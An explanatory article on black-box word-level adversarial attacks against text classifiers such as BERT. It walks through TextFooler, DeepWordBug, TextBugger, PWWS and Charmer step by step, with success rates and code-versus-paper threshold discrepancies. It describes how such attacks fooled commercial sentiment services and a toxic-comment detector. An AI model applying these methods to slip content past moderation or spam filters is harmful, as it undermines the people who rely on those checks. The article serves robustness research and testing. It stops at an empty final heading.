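# Black-box score-based word-level attacks on transformer text classifiers: TextFooler and related methods

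## What a score-based word-level attack is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as positive or negative to a film review, or one of four topics to a news item. A score-based word-level attack makes the classifier give the wrong label by replacing a few words, usually with near-synonyms, while a human reader would still give the right one. The attacker can submit texts and see the classifier's confidence score for each label, but not its internal workings. They use these scores to decide which words to replace and with what. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known such method, TextFooler.

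A sentiment classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Changing "perfect" to "spotless" makes the same classifier rate the sentence as negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%. This example comes from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library that collects such attacks.

### From a text to a score

The usual target is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), a language model from Google built on the transformer, a type of neural network. BERT first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. It adds a special marker at the front, then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A stack of layers (12 in the smaller version of BERT) recomputes every vector using all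 the others. The marker's final vector, 768 numbers long in the smaller version, serves as a summary of the whole text.

Most of BERT's training has nothing to do with labels. It is a masked language model: its developers hid words in a large body of text and trained the network to predict them from the context on both sides. To get a classifier, a developer adds one output layer and trains the whole network further on labelled texts, a step called fine-tuning. The output layer turns the summary vector into one number per label, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

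p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a two-label classifier outputs logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and it predicts the first label. To change that prediction, an attacker must lower the first label's probability below 0.5. Replacing a word with a synonym can do this because "perfect" and "spotless" enter the network as different tokens with different vectors, so they aren't guaranteed to produce similar logits.

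### What counts as an adversarial example

An altered text that fools a model is an adversarial example. Jin and colleagues define it with two conditions. Let F be the classifier, X the original text and X_adv the altered one:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Here Sim measures how similar two texts are, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could simply replace a positive review with a negative one.

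The idea came from work on images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text has no equivalent because, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, two different texts can always be told apart. The attacker needs the correct label to stay the same, and uses a similarity threshold as a proxy for this. Similar texts usually have the same correct label, but not always. The paper gives the example of a classifier that separates modern English from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

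### What the attacker can see

The classifier under attack is the target model (many papers write "victim model"), and each text submitted to it for a prediction is a query. Attacks differ first in what information the attacker gets from the target model. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) sorts text attacks into white-box, soft-label and hard-label. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of attacks on image classifiers, calls soft-label attacks "score-based" and hard-label attacks "decision-based", and adds transfer attacks, which need no access to the target model.

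| Access | What the attacker sees of the target model |
|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including architecture, parameters and gradients |
| Score-based black-box (soft-label) | The probability or logit of each label, for every text submitted |
| Hard-label black-box (decision-based) | The predicted label alone, for every text submitted |
| Transfer | Nothing while building the attack, which relies on a different model, the surrogate |

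TextFooler is a score-based attack. The attacker does not know the target model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only query the model for predictions and confidence scores.

Seeing scores rather than only labels helps an attacker a great deal. Suppose a replacement lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.80. An attacker who sees scores learns that the replacement helped and builds on it, while one who sees only labels gets "positive" both times and learns almost nothing. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which proposes a transfer method, objects that both score-based and label-only attacks need more queries than an attacker can realistically make. How strongly that objection applies depends on the search method, since some methods need far more queries than others.

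### Why attacking words is a search problem

Standard attacks on image classifiers use gradients. The gradient gives the direction in which small pixel changes would most increase the classifier's error, and the attacker changes the image slightly in that direction. This method does not carry over directly to text, because the attacker has to submit actual words, and a slightly changed token vector almost never matches any word in the vocabulary.

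A white-box attacker can still use gradients to estimate how much swapping one word for another would raise the error. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), describes this estimate as the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the new word's vector and the old one's. The estimate assumes that the error changes roughly in a straight line between the two words and that the rest of the text stays fixed. Roth and colleagues doubt that either assumption usually holds, but they note that attacks built on the estimate usually succeed anyway. A score-based attacker has no gradient, so it has to find effective swaps by trial and error.

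Trying everything is out of the question. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the count. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, then each position has T + 1 options, counting the word already there. The number of altered texts is therefore

(T + 1)^W − 1

where the final 1 removes the original. For a 20-word review with 10 substitutes per word that makes 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. At a thousand queries a second, going through them all would take some 21 billion years.

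An attack therefore needs a rule for choosing which few texts to try. Yoo and colleagues score each candidate x′ as 1 − F_y(x′), where F_y is the probability that the target model gives to the correct label y, and the attacker searches for candidates with a high score. The common rule that uses the fewest queries starts with a word importance ranking. The attacker removes or masks each word in turn and sorts the words by how far the probability of the correct label falls. The attacker then works down the list, keeping the best substitute at each position, until the label flips. For the 20-word review, this takes at most 220 queries, with 20 for the ranking and up to 10 for each word. This rule can miss combinations of words that would have worked together, and no such shortcut is guaranteed to find an adversarial example even where one exists.

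### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues, in the *TextAttack* paper, break every attack on a language model into four parts, and most later work uses their vocabulary.

The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires one particular wrong label. With only two labels, there is no difference. The transformation produces candidate changes, for instance by swapping a word for one of its neighbours in a table of word vectors. The constraints reject candidates that differ too much from the original. The search method sets which candidates are sent to the target model and in what order. TextFooler combines an untargeted goal, synonym swaps from word vectors, three main constraints and a greedy search that goes through words in order of importance.

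The attack has access only to the target model's outputs. In a black-box attack on a classifier, the software sends the model a list of texts and receives a list of numbers, according to *TextAttack* (Morris, Yoo and Qi, 2020), a second paper about the library.

The transformation and constraints together determine the search space, which is the set of altered texts the attack is allowed to use. Loosening a constraint enlarges this space, so more of its texts will fool the classifier and the success rate rises with no improvement in the search. For this reason, the documentation of TextAttack (version 0.3.11, August 2026) still advises against comparing its ready-made attacks in their default form.

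### Constraints

Two of the common constraints concern meaning. *Word-vector similarity* compares the old word with the new one. An embedding gives each word a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close they are, with 1 meaning they point the same way. Ordinary embeddings place words together when they occur in similar contexts, so "fast" and "slow" end up close to each other. Attackers therefore prefer counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted after training to move synonyms together and antonyms apart. Even these have only one vector per word, as Roth and colleagues note, so the nearest neighbour may be a synonym for the wrong sense.

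*Sentence-encoder similarity* compares the two texts as wholes. An encoder turns each text into a single vector, and the attack accepts a change only if the cosine between the vectors stays above a threshold. The usual encoder is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), whose scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgements on a standard test of sentence similarity. That is respectable for an automatic measure, but substitutions that a reader would reject can still pass the threshold.

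Three constraints address grammar and fluency. A *part-of-speech* constraint allows only nouns to replace nouns and verbs to replace verbs, which rules out some wrong senses as well as some bad grammar. A *grammar check* limits the number of new errors detected by a proofreading program, typically LanguageTool, which has thousands of hand-written rules for English. *Language-model fluency* uses a model that estimates how probable each word is in its context. The attack discards words whose probability is too low, or texts whose perplexity is too high. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the word probabilities, so a text full of unlikely words scores high.

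*Edit distance* counts character changes and ignores meaning. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. "Film" and "films" are at distance 1 because of the added letter, and "film" and "flim" are at distance 2 because swapping two neighbouring letters takes two substitutions. "Perfect" and "spotless" are at distance 6 although they mean nearly the same thing, while "funny" and "sunny" are at distance 1 although they mean quite different things. An edit-distance limit therefore suits attacks that misspell words but is of little use for attacks that replace them. The natural limit for replacement is on the number or share of words changed, and many attacks also avoid changing function words such as "the" or changing the same word twice.

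The right constraints depend on the attacker's goal. In the re-evaluation paper, Morris and colleagues give the example of someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector, who needs correct grammar. They also name a requirement that none of these tests measures directly, which is that a reader should not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line and is grammatical enough, but readers would not take it for the original. Later tests with human readers cast doubt on whether the usual thresholds preserve even the meaning.

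### Measures

Two numbers describe how often an attack works, and papers do not always report the same one. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the target model still classifies correctly once the attack has run. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns into errors. Texts that the model already got wrong count in the first and drop out of the second. If A₀ is the accuracy before the attack and A₁ the accuracy after it, then

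success rate = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 film reviews from the MR dataset, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. BERT had classified 860 reviews correctly and the attack flipped 745 of them, so the attack's success rate was 745 / 860 = 86.6%. The success rate also depends on the classifier's original accuracy, so an attack that leaves a classifier at 10% accuracy has a success rate of 89.5% if the classifier began at 95%, and 85.7% if it began at 70%.

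Papers also report the perturbation rate, which is the percentage of a text's words that the attack changed; the similarity between the original and altered text, often measured with USE; and the average number of queries per text. Against BERT on MR, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words, roughly three in a 20-word review, and used 166 queries. A success rate is hard to interpret without these figures, because an attack that is allowed to rewrite half the text will nearly always succeed.

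### The recurring datasets

The same six English datasets come back in paper after paper. The average lengths are those that Jin and colleagues report, in words.

| Dataset | Task | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 20 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews, positive or negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews, positive (4 or 5 stars) or negative (1 or 2) | 152 |
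| AG News | News items: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 43 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs derived from image captions: entailment, contradiction or neutral | 8 |
| MNLI | The same task on mixed sources, including fiction, speech and government reports | 11 |

SNLI and MNLI test textual entailment, where the classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Attacks on these datasets often alter only the hypothesis, which can be as short as "A man is sleeping". With so few words, each change is more likely to alter the correct answer. A 215-word IMDB review offers far more places to make a change, and readers can still tell the reviewer's opinion from the unchanged text, but ranking its words alone takes more than two hundred queries.

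## Misspellings under an edit-distance limit and the first synonym searches, 2017 to 2019

Early attacks on text classifiers relied on gradients. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2017 Samanta and Mehta collected synonyms, typos and genre-specific keywords as candidate replacements and chose among them using the gradient. In 2018 and 2019 several groups built attacks that needed only the target model's scores. Some misspelled the words that mattered most and others replaced them with synonyms, mostly against architectures older than BERT.

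### Misspelling the important words

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. DeepWordBug ranks the words of a text and then misspells the top-ranked ones. They tried four ways of scoring a word. In the table, F is the target model's score for the text in brackets, and "unknown" is the entry that a word-level network reserves for words outside its dictionary.

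| Score of word xᵢ | Formula |
|---|---|
| Replace-1 | F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … unknown … xₙ) |
| Temporal head | F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) |
| Temporal tail | F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ) |
| Combined | temporal head + λ × temporal tail |

For the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the temporal head score compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my", and the temporal tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". Gao and colleagues designed both scores for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Their main target was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common recurrent network, but they also attacked a convolutional network that reads single characters.

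DeepWordBug misspells words using four kinds of edit. It can turn "Team" into "Taem" by swapping neighbouring letters, "Texm" by substitution, "Tem" by deletion or "Tezam" by insertion. The swap has an edit distance of 2 and the others 1. The attacker sets a maximum total edit distance, and the algorithm misspells words in the order of the ranking until it reaches that limit. It picks the letters at random and doesn't query the model again to see whether a misspelling helped.

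Random letter changes are enough to hide a word from a word-level network, because the network gives every string outside its dictionary the same "unknown" vector. A random typo almost never produces another known word, since there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a typical dictionary holds no more than 50,000 words. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that the type of edit made little difference, except that swaps did worse because they use up the edit allowance twice as fast.

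Unlike an LSTM with a fixed dictionary, BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces. Fine-tuning on film reviews trains it to associate the token for "terrible" with a negative review, but "terribel" has no token of its own. BERT represents it with fragments, perhaps "terri" and "bel", that appeared mostly in unrelated words during training. The typo thus replaces a familiar vector with several unfamiliar ones. BERT may still infer the meaning from the surrounding words, so a typo is less certain to do damage than it is against the LSTM.

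With a maximum edit distance of 30, DeepWordBug cut the LSTM's accuracy on AG News from 90.5% to 24.8% using the combined score, and to 21.3% using the temporal tail score. Misspelling randomly chosen words left it at 89.3%. The measured scores also worked better than a white-box ranking based on gradients. On Amazon reviews, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 36.2% with the combined score but only to 86.9% with gradients. With the best scoring function, DeepWordBug removed an average of 68% of the LSTM's original accuracy and 48% of the character network's across eight datasets.

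However, 30 edits is a loose limit for short texts. AG News items averaged 41 words, so at one edit per word the attack could misspell nearly three-quarters of the words in an average item. For spam emails, which averaged 190 words, the same limit was 16% of the words. Vijayaraghavan (2019) warned in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* that too many misspellings could irreversibly change a text's meaning.

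### Attacks on commercial services

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) used the scores to choose the edit as well as the word. For each important word, the attack generates five kinds of change and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most. For "foolish" these could be "f oolish" (an added space), "folish" (a deleted letter), "fooilsh" (two adjacent letters swapped), "fo0lish" (a lookalike character) and "silly" (a word with a nearby vector). The attack stops when the label flips, and fails if the USE similarity to the original falls to 0.8 or below.

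Ranking every word of a long review takes many queries, so TextBugger begins with sentences. It submits each sentence to the target model separately, drops those that the model labels differently from the whole text, and starts with the one that the model labels with the highest confidence. It then ranks the words by deleting each in turn.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on ten sentiment-analysis services and models. These are the results for IMDB reviews on the 2018 versions of four large companies' services.

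| Service | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug success rate | TextBugger success rate | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% |

DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in this comparison. Three edits moved one review from 100% negative to 89% positive on Amazon's service: "UnfOrtunately" with a capital O, "terrible" with a lookalike character, and "wea k" with a space. Google's Perspective, which detects toxic comments, was harder to fool. TextBugger's success rate against it was 60.1%, and DeepWordBug's was 33.5%. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version.

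In a study, 297 crowd workers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones, and spotted only about 30% of the planted changes. When Li and colleagues first ran the altered texts through Microsoft's context-aware spelling checker, the attack's success rate on IMDB fell from 70.1% to 22.2% against Google and from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon. But the checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, and Li and colleagues suggested that attackers could use more of those.

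*ReinforceBug* (2021), which proposes a competing attack, disputes how small TextBugger's changes are. In its tests, TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words on average, and 97.67% of the web addresses in a set of Twitter messages. An altered address no longer leads where the sender intended, so a spammer would gain nothing from getting the message past a filter. The figures come from different datasets and target models, so they don't show that the 2018 results were wrong, but they suggest that the low word counts on IMDB are partly due to the length of the reviews.

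### Evolving a text by synonyms

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, did without misspellings. They replaced words with synonyms and searched for good combinations using a genetic algorithm, a method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the best. It works as follows:

1. **Mutation.** Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. Find its eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and discard any that are too far away. A language model then ranks the rest by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the top four remain. Submit the text with each of these and keep the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.
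2. **Population.** Mutate the original 60 times to get 60 altered texts.
3. **Selection.** Score each text by the probability of the wrong label. If the best text already gets that label, stop. Otherwise keep it unchanged and draw parents from the population, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be drawn.
4. **Crossover.** Build each child by taking every word from one of its two parents at random, then mutate the child.
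5. **Repeat** selection and crossover for up to 20 generations.

If one parent has "horrific" in place of "terrible" and another has "youngsters" in place of "kids", their child may inherit both changes, a combination that a greedy search could miss. But the search needs many queries. At four queries per mutation, an unsuccessful run of 20 generations takes about 5,000, even if the attacker reuses every score.

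The genetic search succeeded on 97% of reviews against an LSTM trained on IMDB, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search using the same mutation without a population succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. The genetic search succeeded on 70% of SNLI examples against a simpler feed-forward network. In one example, replacing "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line" changed the network's prediction from entailment to contradiction. Neither target was a transformer, and the IMDB reviews had at most 100 words.

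Alzantot and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to read altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also compared the original and altered texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and their average rating was 2.23. This is close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, replaced the genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is an altered text that copies words from its own best version so far and from the best text found by the whole swarm, with probabilities that change from round to round. Random mutations keep the search from settling too early. Zang and colleagues tested the method on BERT. With WordNet synonyms on IMDB, the swarm succeeded on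 96.2% of texts, compared with 92.9% for the genetic algorithm and 73.0% for a greedy search. They also tried substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units and offered three to four times as many substitutes per word. This raised the swarm's success rate from 80.9% to 91.2% on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. Human judges gave the original label to only 72% of the successful SST-2 attacks on BERT, compared with 90% of unaltered sentences. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) reuses the swarm search with associated words instead of synonyms. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still uses genetic search, applying it to several pre-trained models.

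### Weighting a synonym by the word's importance

A greedy search takes less computation than a population-based search, but its success depends on the order in which it replaces words. Ranking words by importance alone may not work well, because an important word might have no useful synonym while a minor word might have a very damaging one. Ren and colleagues therefore ranked words by both their importance and the effect of replacing them with a synonym, in a method called probability weighted word saliency (PWWS).

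The attack measures two quantities for each word wᵢ. The saliency S(wᵢ) is the fall in the correct label's probability when "unknown" replaces the word. ΔPᵢ is the largest fall that any of its synonyms achieves. PWWS then ranks the words by

H(wᵢ) = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

where softmax(S)ᵢ = exp(S(wᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(S(wⱼ)), summed over all words of the text.

Suppose a classifier rates the two-word review "Dreadful film" as negative with probability 0.90. The numbers here are invented.

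| Word | Probability with "unknown" | S | softmax(S) | Probability with best synonym | ΔP | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.124 |
| film | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.113 |

PWWS replaces "dreadful" first, even though the synonym for "film" lowers the negative probability more. The classifier still labels the review negative, with probability 0.70, so the attack moves on to "film". The softmax limits the influence of saliency, giving "dreadful" only 1.65 times the weight of "film" despite six times the saliency. "Film" would have come first if its synonym had lowered the probability by more than 0.33.

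PWWS computes the whole ranking from the original text, so it tests every synonym of every word before making its first replacement and ignores how one replacement may change the effect of the next. It still reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.55% to 5.50% by changing 3.81% of the words. Ranking by saliency alone, with the same source of synonyms, reduced accuracy to 9.64% but changed 14.38% of the words, so the main benefit of the formula was fewer changes. PWWS was less effective on AG News, where the same type of network kept 56.72% accuracy after 16.76% of the words were changed.

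PWWS takes its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. It also replaces named entities, such as people and places, with entities of the same type that are frequent in texts with other labels. These replacements can change facts. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the only replacement in a hostile film review turns the rating from "1/10" into "7", and the classifier's prediction changes from 83% negative to 90% positive. The rest of the review is still clearly hostile, but the mistake is understandable because a 7 suggests a better rating than 1/10.

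### What the two constraints permit

An edit-distance limit and a synonym rule allow very different changes. The table compares a limit of four edits with a rule that every change must replace a word with a synonym or similar entity.

| Change | Edit distance | Within four edits? | Allowed as a replacement? | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" → "terible" | 1 | Yes | No, it is a misspelling | None |
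| "good" → "not good" | 4 | Yes | No, it adds a word | Reversed |
| "terrible" → "horrific" | 5 | No | Yes | Very small |
| "1/10" → "7" | 4 | Yes | Yes, in PWWS | Different rating |

Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning with four character edits, fewer than it takes to replace "terrible" with a good synonym. Even one edit can change the correct answer, as in Zang and colleagues' example of changing "she" to "he" in the input to a classifier that identifies gender. DeepWordBug and TextBugger mostly avoid such reversals because they alter existing words instead of inserting new ones, so their choice of edits protects the meaning more than the edit-distance limit does.

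Edit distance has the advantage that everyone who computes it gets the same number, whereas the permitted synonyms depend on the attacker's thesaurus or word vectors. Researchers can therefore state precisely what it means for a classifier to withstand every change of up to k edits, and later work tries to prove that some classifiers do.

### Charmer and the return of character edits

Spelling correction made many researchers lose interest in character attacks. Ren and colleagues left DeepWordBug out of their comparison, arguing that a spelling checker could easily defeat it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) challenged this view with Charmer, an attack that needs the target model's score for each label but no gradients.

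Charmer treats every character, every gap between characters and both ends of the text as places for an edit, so "Hello" has 11 of them. It puts a space in each place in turn, or deletes the space if there already is one, and measures the effect on

loss = highest score of any wrong label − score of the correct label

Charmer keeps the few places with the highest loss, tries deletion and every character of the alphabet at each, and makes the single edit that raises the loss most. If the label has not changed, it ranks all the places again and makes another edit. DeepWordBug ranked only once, so it could not account for how its earlier edits had changed the importance of the remaining words. Repeated ranking takes many queries because Charmer tests every place before each edit, and a 200-character text has 401 places.

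Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News.

| Attack | Success rate | Average edit distance | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 50.85% | 19.79 | 0.90 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.78 |
| TextFooler | 78.98% | 53.18 | 0.84 |
| Charmer | 98.51% | 3.68 | 0.95 |

Replacing whole words always takes many character edits, so the gap in edit distance between Charmer and TextFooler is not very informative by itself. DeepWordBug is a closer comparison because it also edits characters, and Charmer succeeded far more often than it did with a third of the edits. Against RoBERTa, a later model with the same design as BERT, Charmer succeeded on 96.88% of texts with 3.73 edits. A faster version that tests fewer places still succeeded on 95.86% of texts against BERT, with 4.85 edits.

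Typo correctors stopped Charmer only under strict assumptions, such as that the attacker never adds or deletes a space. Under all these assumptions, Charmer's success rate could be as low as 0.96%, but dropping one could raise it to 98.09%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also report success rates above 95% against Llama 2 and Vicuna, two large language models from 2023, used as classifiers.

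## TextFooler step by step, 2019 to 2020

Jin and colleagues wanted to fool strong classifiers, including BERT, without misspelling anything. They also wanted people to give the altered text its original label, find that it means the same, and read it as natural English. Like DeepWordBug, TextFooler ranks the words of a text and then changes them in order, but it also queries the target model about each possible replacement and uses the scores to choose which one to keep.

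One of the paper's examples is the negative review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and an LSTM then labelled the review positive. The steps below apply TextFooler to this review, using invented scores.

### Ranking the words

The attack submits the whole review and records the probability of the correct label. It then deletes one word at a time and submits each shortened review. Let X be the text, X∖w the text without the word w, Y the correct label and F_Y its probability. If the predicted label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of w is the fall in that probability:

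I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the prediction to some other label Ȳ, the formula adds the rise in the probability of Ȳ:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X)]

Suppose the classifier gives the review a 0.90 probability of being negative. Removing "situations" lowers that probability to 0.55. The label is still negative, so the importance of "situations" is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. Removing "contrived" instead lowers the probability to 0.40 and flips the label to positive. Because the label flips, the importance of "contrived" also includes the rise in the positive probability from 0.10 to 0.60, which makes it (0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.00.

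With only two labels, the extra term doesn't change the ranking. Any probability one label loses goes to the other, so the formula doubles the scores of words that already had the largest falls. With more labels, the order can change. For example, a classifier might rate a news item as "world" with probability 0.50 and "business" with 0.40. Deleting one word lowers "world" to 0.35 but leaves it as the top label, so that word's importance is 0.15. Deleting another lowers "world" only to 0.42 but raises "business" to 0.50, so that word scores 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 and ranks higher despite the smaller fall in "world".

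*TextFool*, an earlier draft of the TextFooler paper, describes replacing each word with the "unknown" entry instead of deleting it. Yet the draft and the published paper report identical results against BERT, including the number of queries, on every dataset except Yelp. One of the two descriptions therefore probably doesn't match the code that produced the results.

The attack next removes stop words from the ranking. These are very common words such as "the", "when" and "none", which Jin and colleagues protect from replacement to avoid breaking the grammar. In the example, this removes "the", "in", "are" and "from", leaving eight of the twelve words. The attack has already used a query on each of the four removed words, because it scores every word before it removes any.

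The stop-word rule also protects some of the meaning. TextAttack's stop-word list, which its developers took from the public TextFooler code, includes "not", "no", "never" and "cannot", so the attack can't replace those negations. But the list omits "hardly". In one of the ten randomly chosen attacks on film reviews that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". BERT's prediction went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive, and many readers would also take the new phrase as praise.

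### Finding and filtering replacements

The attack now takes the highest-ranked word, "contrived", and finds its 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted embeddings. It keeps those whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold δ, which the paper sets at 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose these embeddings because they had the best results on SimLex-999, which tests how well a model judges whether two words mean the same thing. More neighbours or a lower threshold would give the attack more candidates, but the altered text would be less similar to the original.

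A part-of-speech filter then drops every candidate with a different part of speech from the original word. The attack substitutes each remaining candidate into the sentence and measures the new text's similarity to the original with USE. If the cosine similarity is above a threshold ε, the candidate goes to the target model.

Here is how this might look for "contrived", with a word threshold of 0.7 and a text threshold of 0.88. All the candidates except "engineered" are also invented.

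| Candidate | Word similarity | Same part of speech? | Text similarity | Probability of "negative" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| elaborate | 0.55 | – | – | – | Word too different |
| contrivance | 0.81 | No | – | – | Wrong part of speech |
| plotted | 0.72 | Yes | 0.84 | – | Text too different |
| manufactured | 0.78 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.74 | Passes every filter |
| engineered | 0.74 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.62 | Passes every filter, lowest score |

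Only the last two require a query to the target model. The word vectors, the tagger and the sentence encoder all run on the attacker's own machine, so rejecting a candidate with them uses no queries.

### Choosing a replacement

If any surviving candidates flip the label, the attack uses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label, or leaves the word unchanged if none reduces it, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without flipping the label.

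Neither "manufactured" nor "engineered" flips the label, so the attack keeps "engineered", which lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.62. It then moves on to "situations" in the altered review: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered situations, are totally estranged from reality."

Suppose the best replacement for "situations" is "circumstances", which lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.53. Two candidates for "totally" then flip the label. "Altogether" lowers the probability to 0.31 and "fully" only to 0.46, but "fully" keeps the text more similar to the original, so the attack picks it and returns the sentence printed in the paper.

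TextFooler prioritizes similarity to the original text over the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, so it often stops just past the point where the label changes. Nine of the ten attacks that Morris and colleagues print succeeded, and in seven of those BERT's confidence in the wrong label was below 66%. BERT had classified most of the original texts with over 99% confidence. A slightly different classifier could easily give the altered texts their original labels, which may help explain why most of the IMDB reviews that fooled BERT did not fool the other two models that Jin and colleagues tried.

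The search is greedy in that it never goes back to a word. It also never updates the ranking, so if substituting "engineered" makes "situations" matter less, "situations" still keeps its place in the order. Unlike PWWS, it tests each candidate in the text as altered so far, and it doesn't test the synonyms of low-ranked words if it can flip the label without them.

### What the thresholds really were

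Sources disagree about how strict these filters were. Jin and colleagues give the word-similarity threshold as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler used 0.5. The TextFooler recipe in TextAttack also uses 0.5 because, according to a comment in its source code, the released code and some test results pointed to that value rather than the paper's 0.7.

A minimum cosine of 0.7 allows two word vectors to be up to 46 degrees apart, and 0.5 allows up to 60. In the example, 0.5 would have let "elaborate" through to the next filter. With more candidates per word, the attack has more ways to flip the label, so one that actually used 0.7 would probably succeed less often than the published figures suggest.

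For the text threshold ε, the description of the method gives no number at all. According to the recipe's comments, the released code was meant to require an angular similarity of 0.5, but contained a mistake. Angular similarity is normally

1 − θ / π

where θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians. The code left out the division by π and accepted a text if 1 − θ was at least 0.5, so θ could be no more than 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. That corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.88. With the division in place, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees and filtered out almost nothing. The mistake made the attack considerably stricter, and TextAttack reproduces its effect by setting the threshold at 0.84 on the correct scale.

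Jin and colleagues write that the similarity filter compares each candidate text with the source text, but in their pseudocode it compares the candidate with the current altered text. The pseudocode uses the original only for the final choice among candidates that flip the label. TextAttack's filter follows the pseudocode. The two comparisons are the same for the first replacement, but with the pseudocode's version, later replacements can move the text further from the original than the threshold allows. If each step can turn the sentence vector by about 29 degrees (a cosine of 0.88), two steps can turn it by about 57 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.54 with the original.

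The recipe is looser in two other ways. Its part-of-speech filter lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which the paper doesn't mention. This may explain another attack printed by Morris and colleagues, in which "forces us to confront" in a review became "vigour we to confronted". The recipe's USE filter also compares passages of 15 words and skips any shorter text, so it would skip the 12-word review in the example.

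### The tests on BERT and other models

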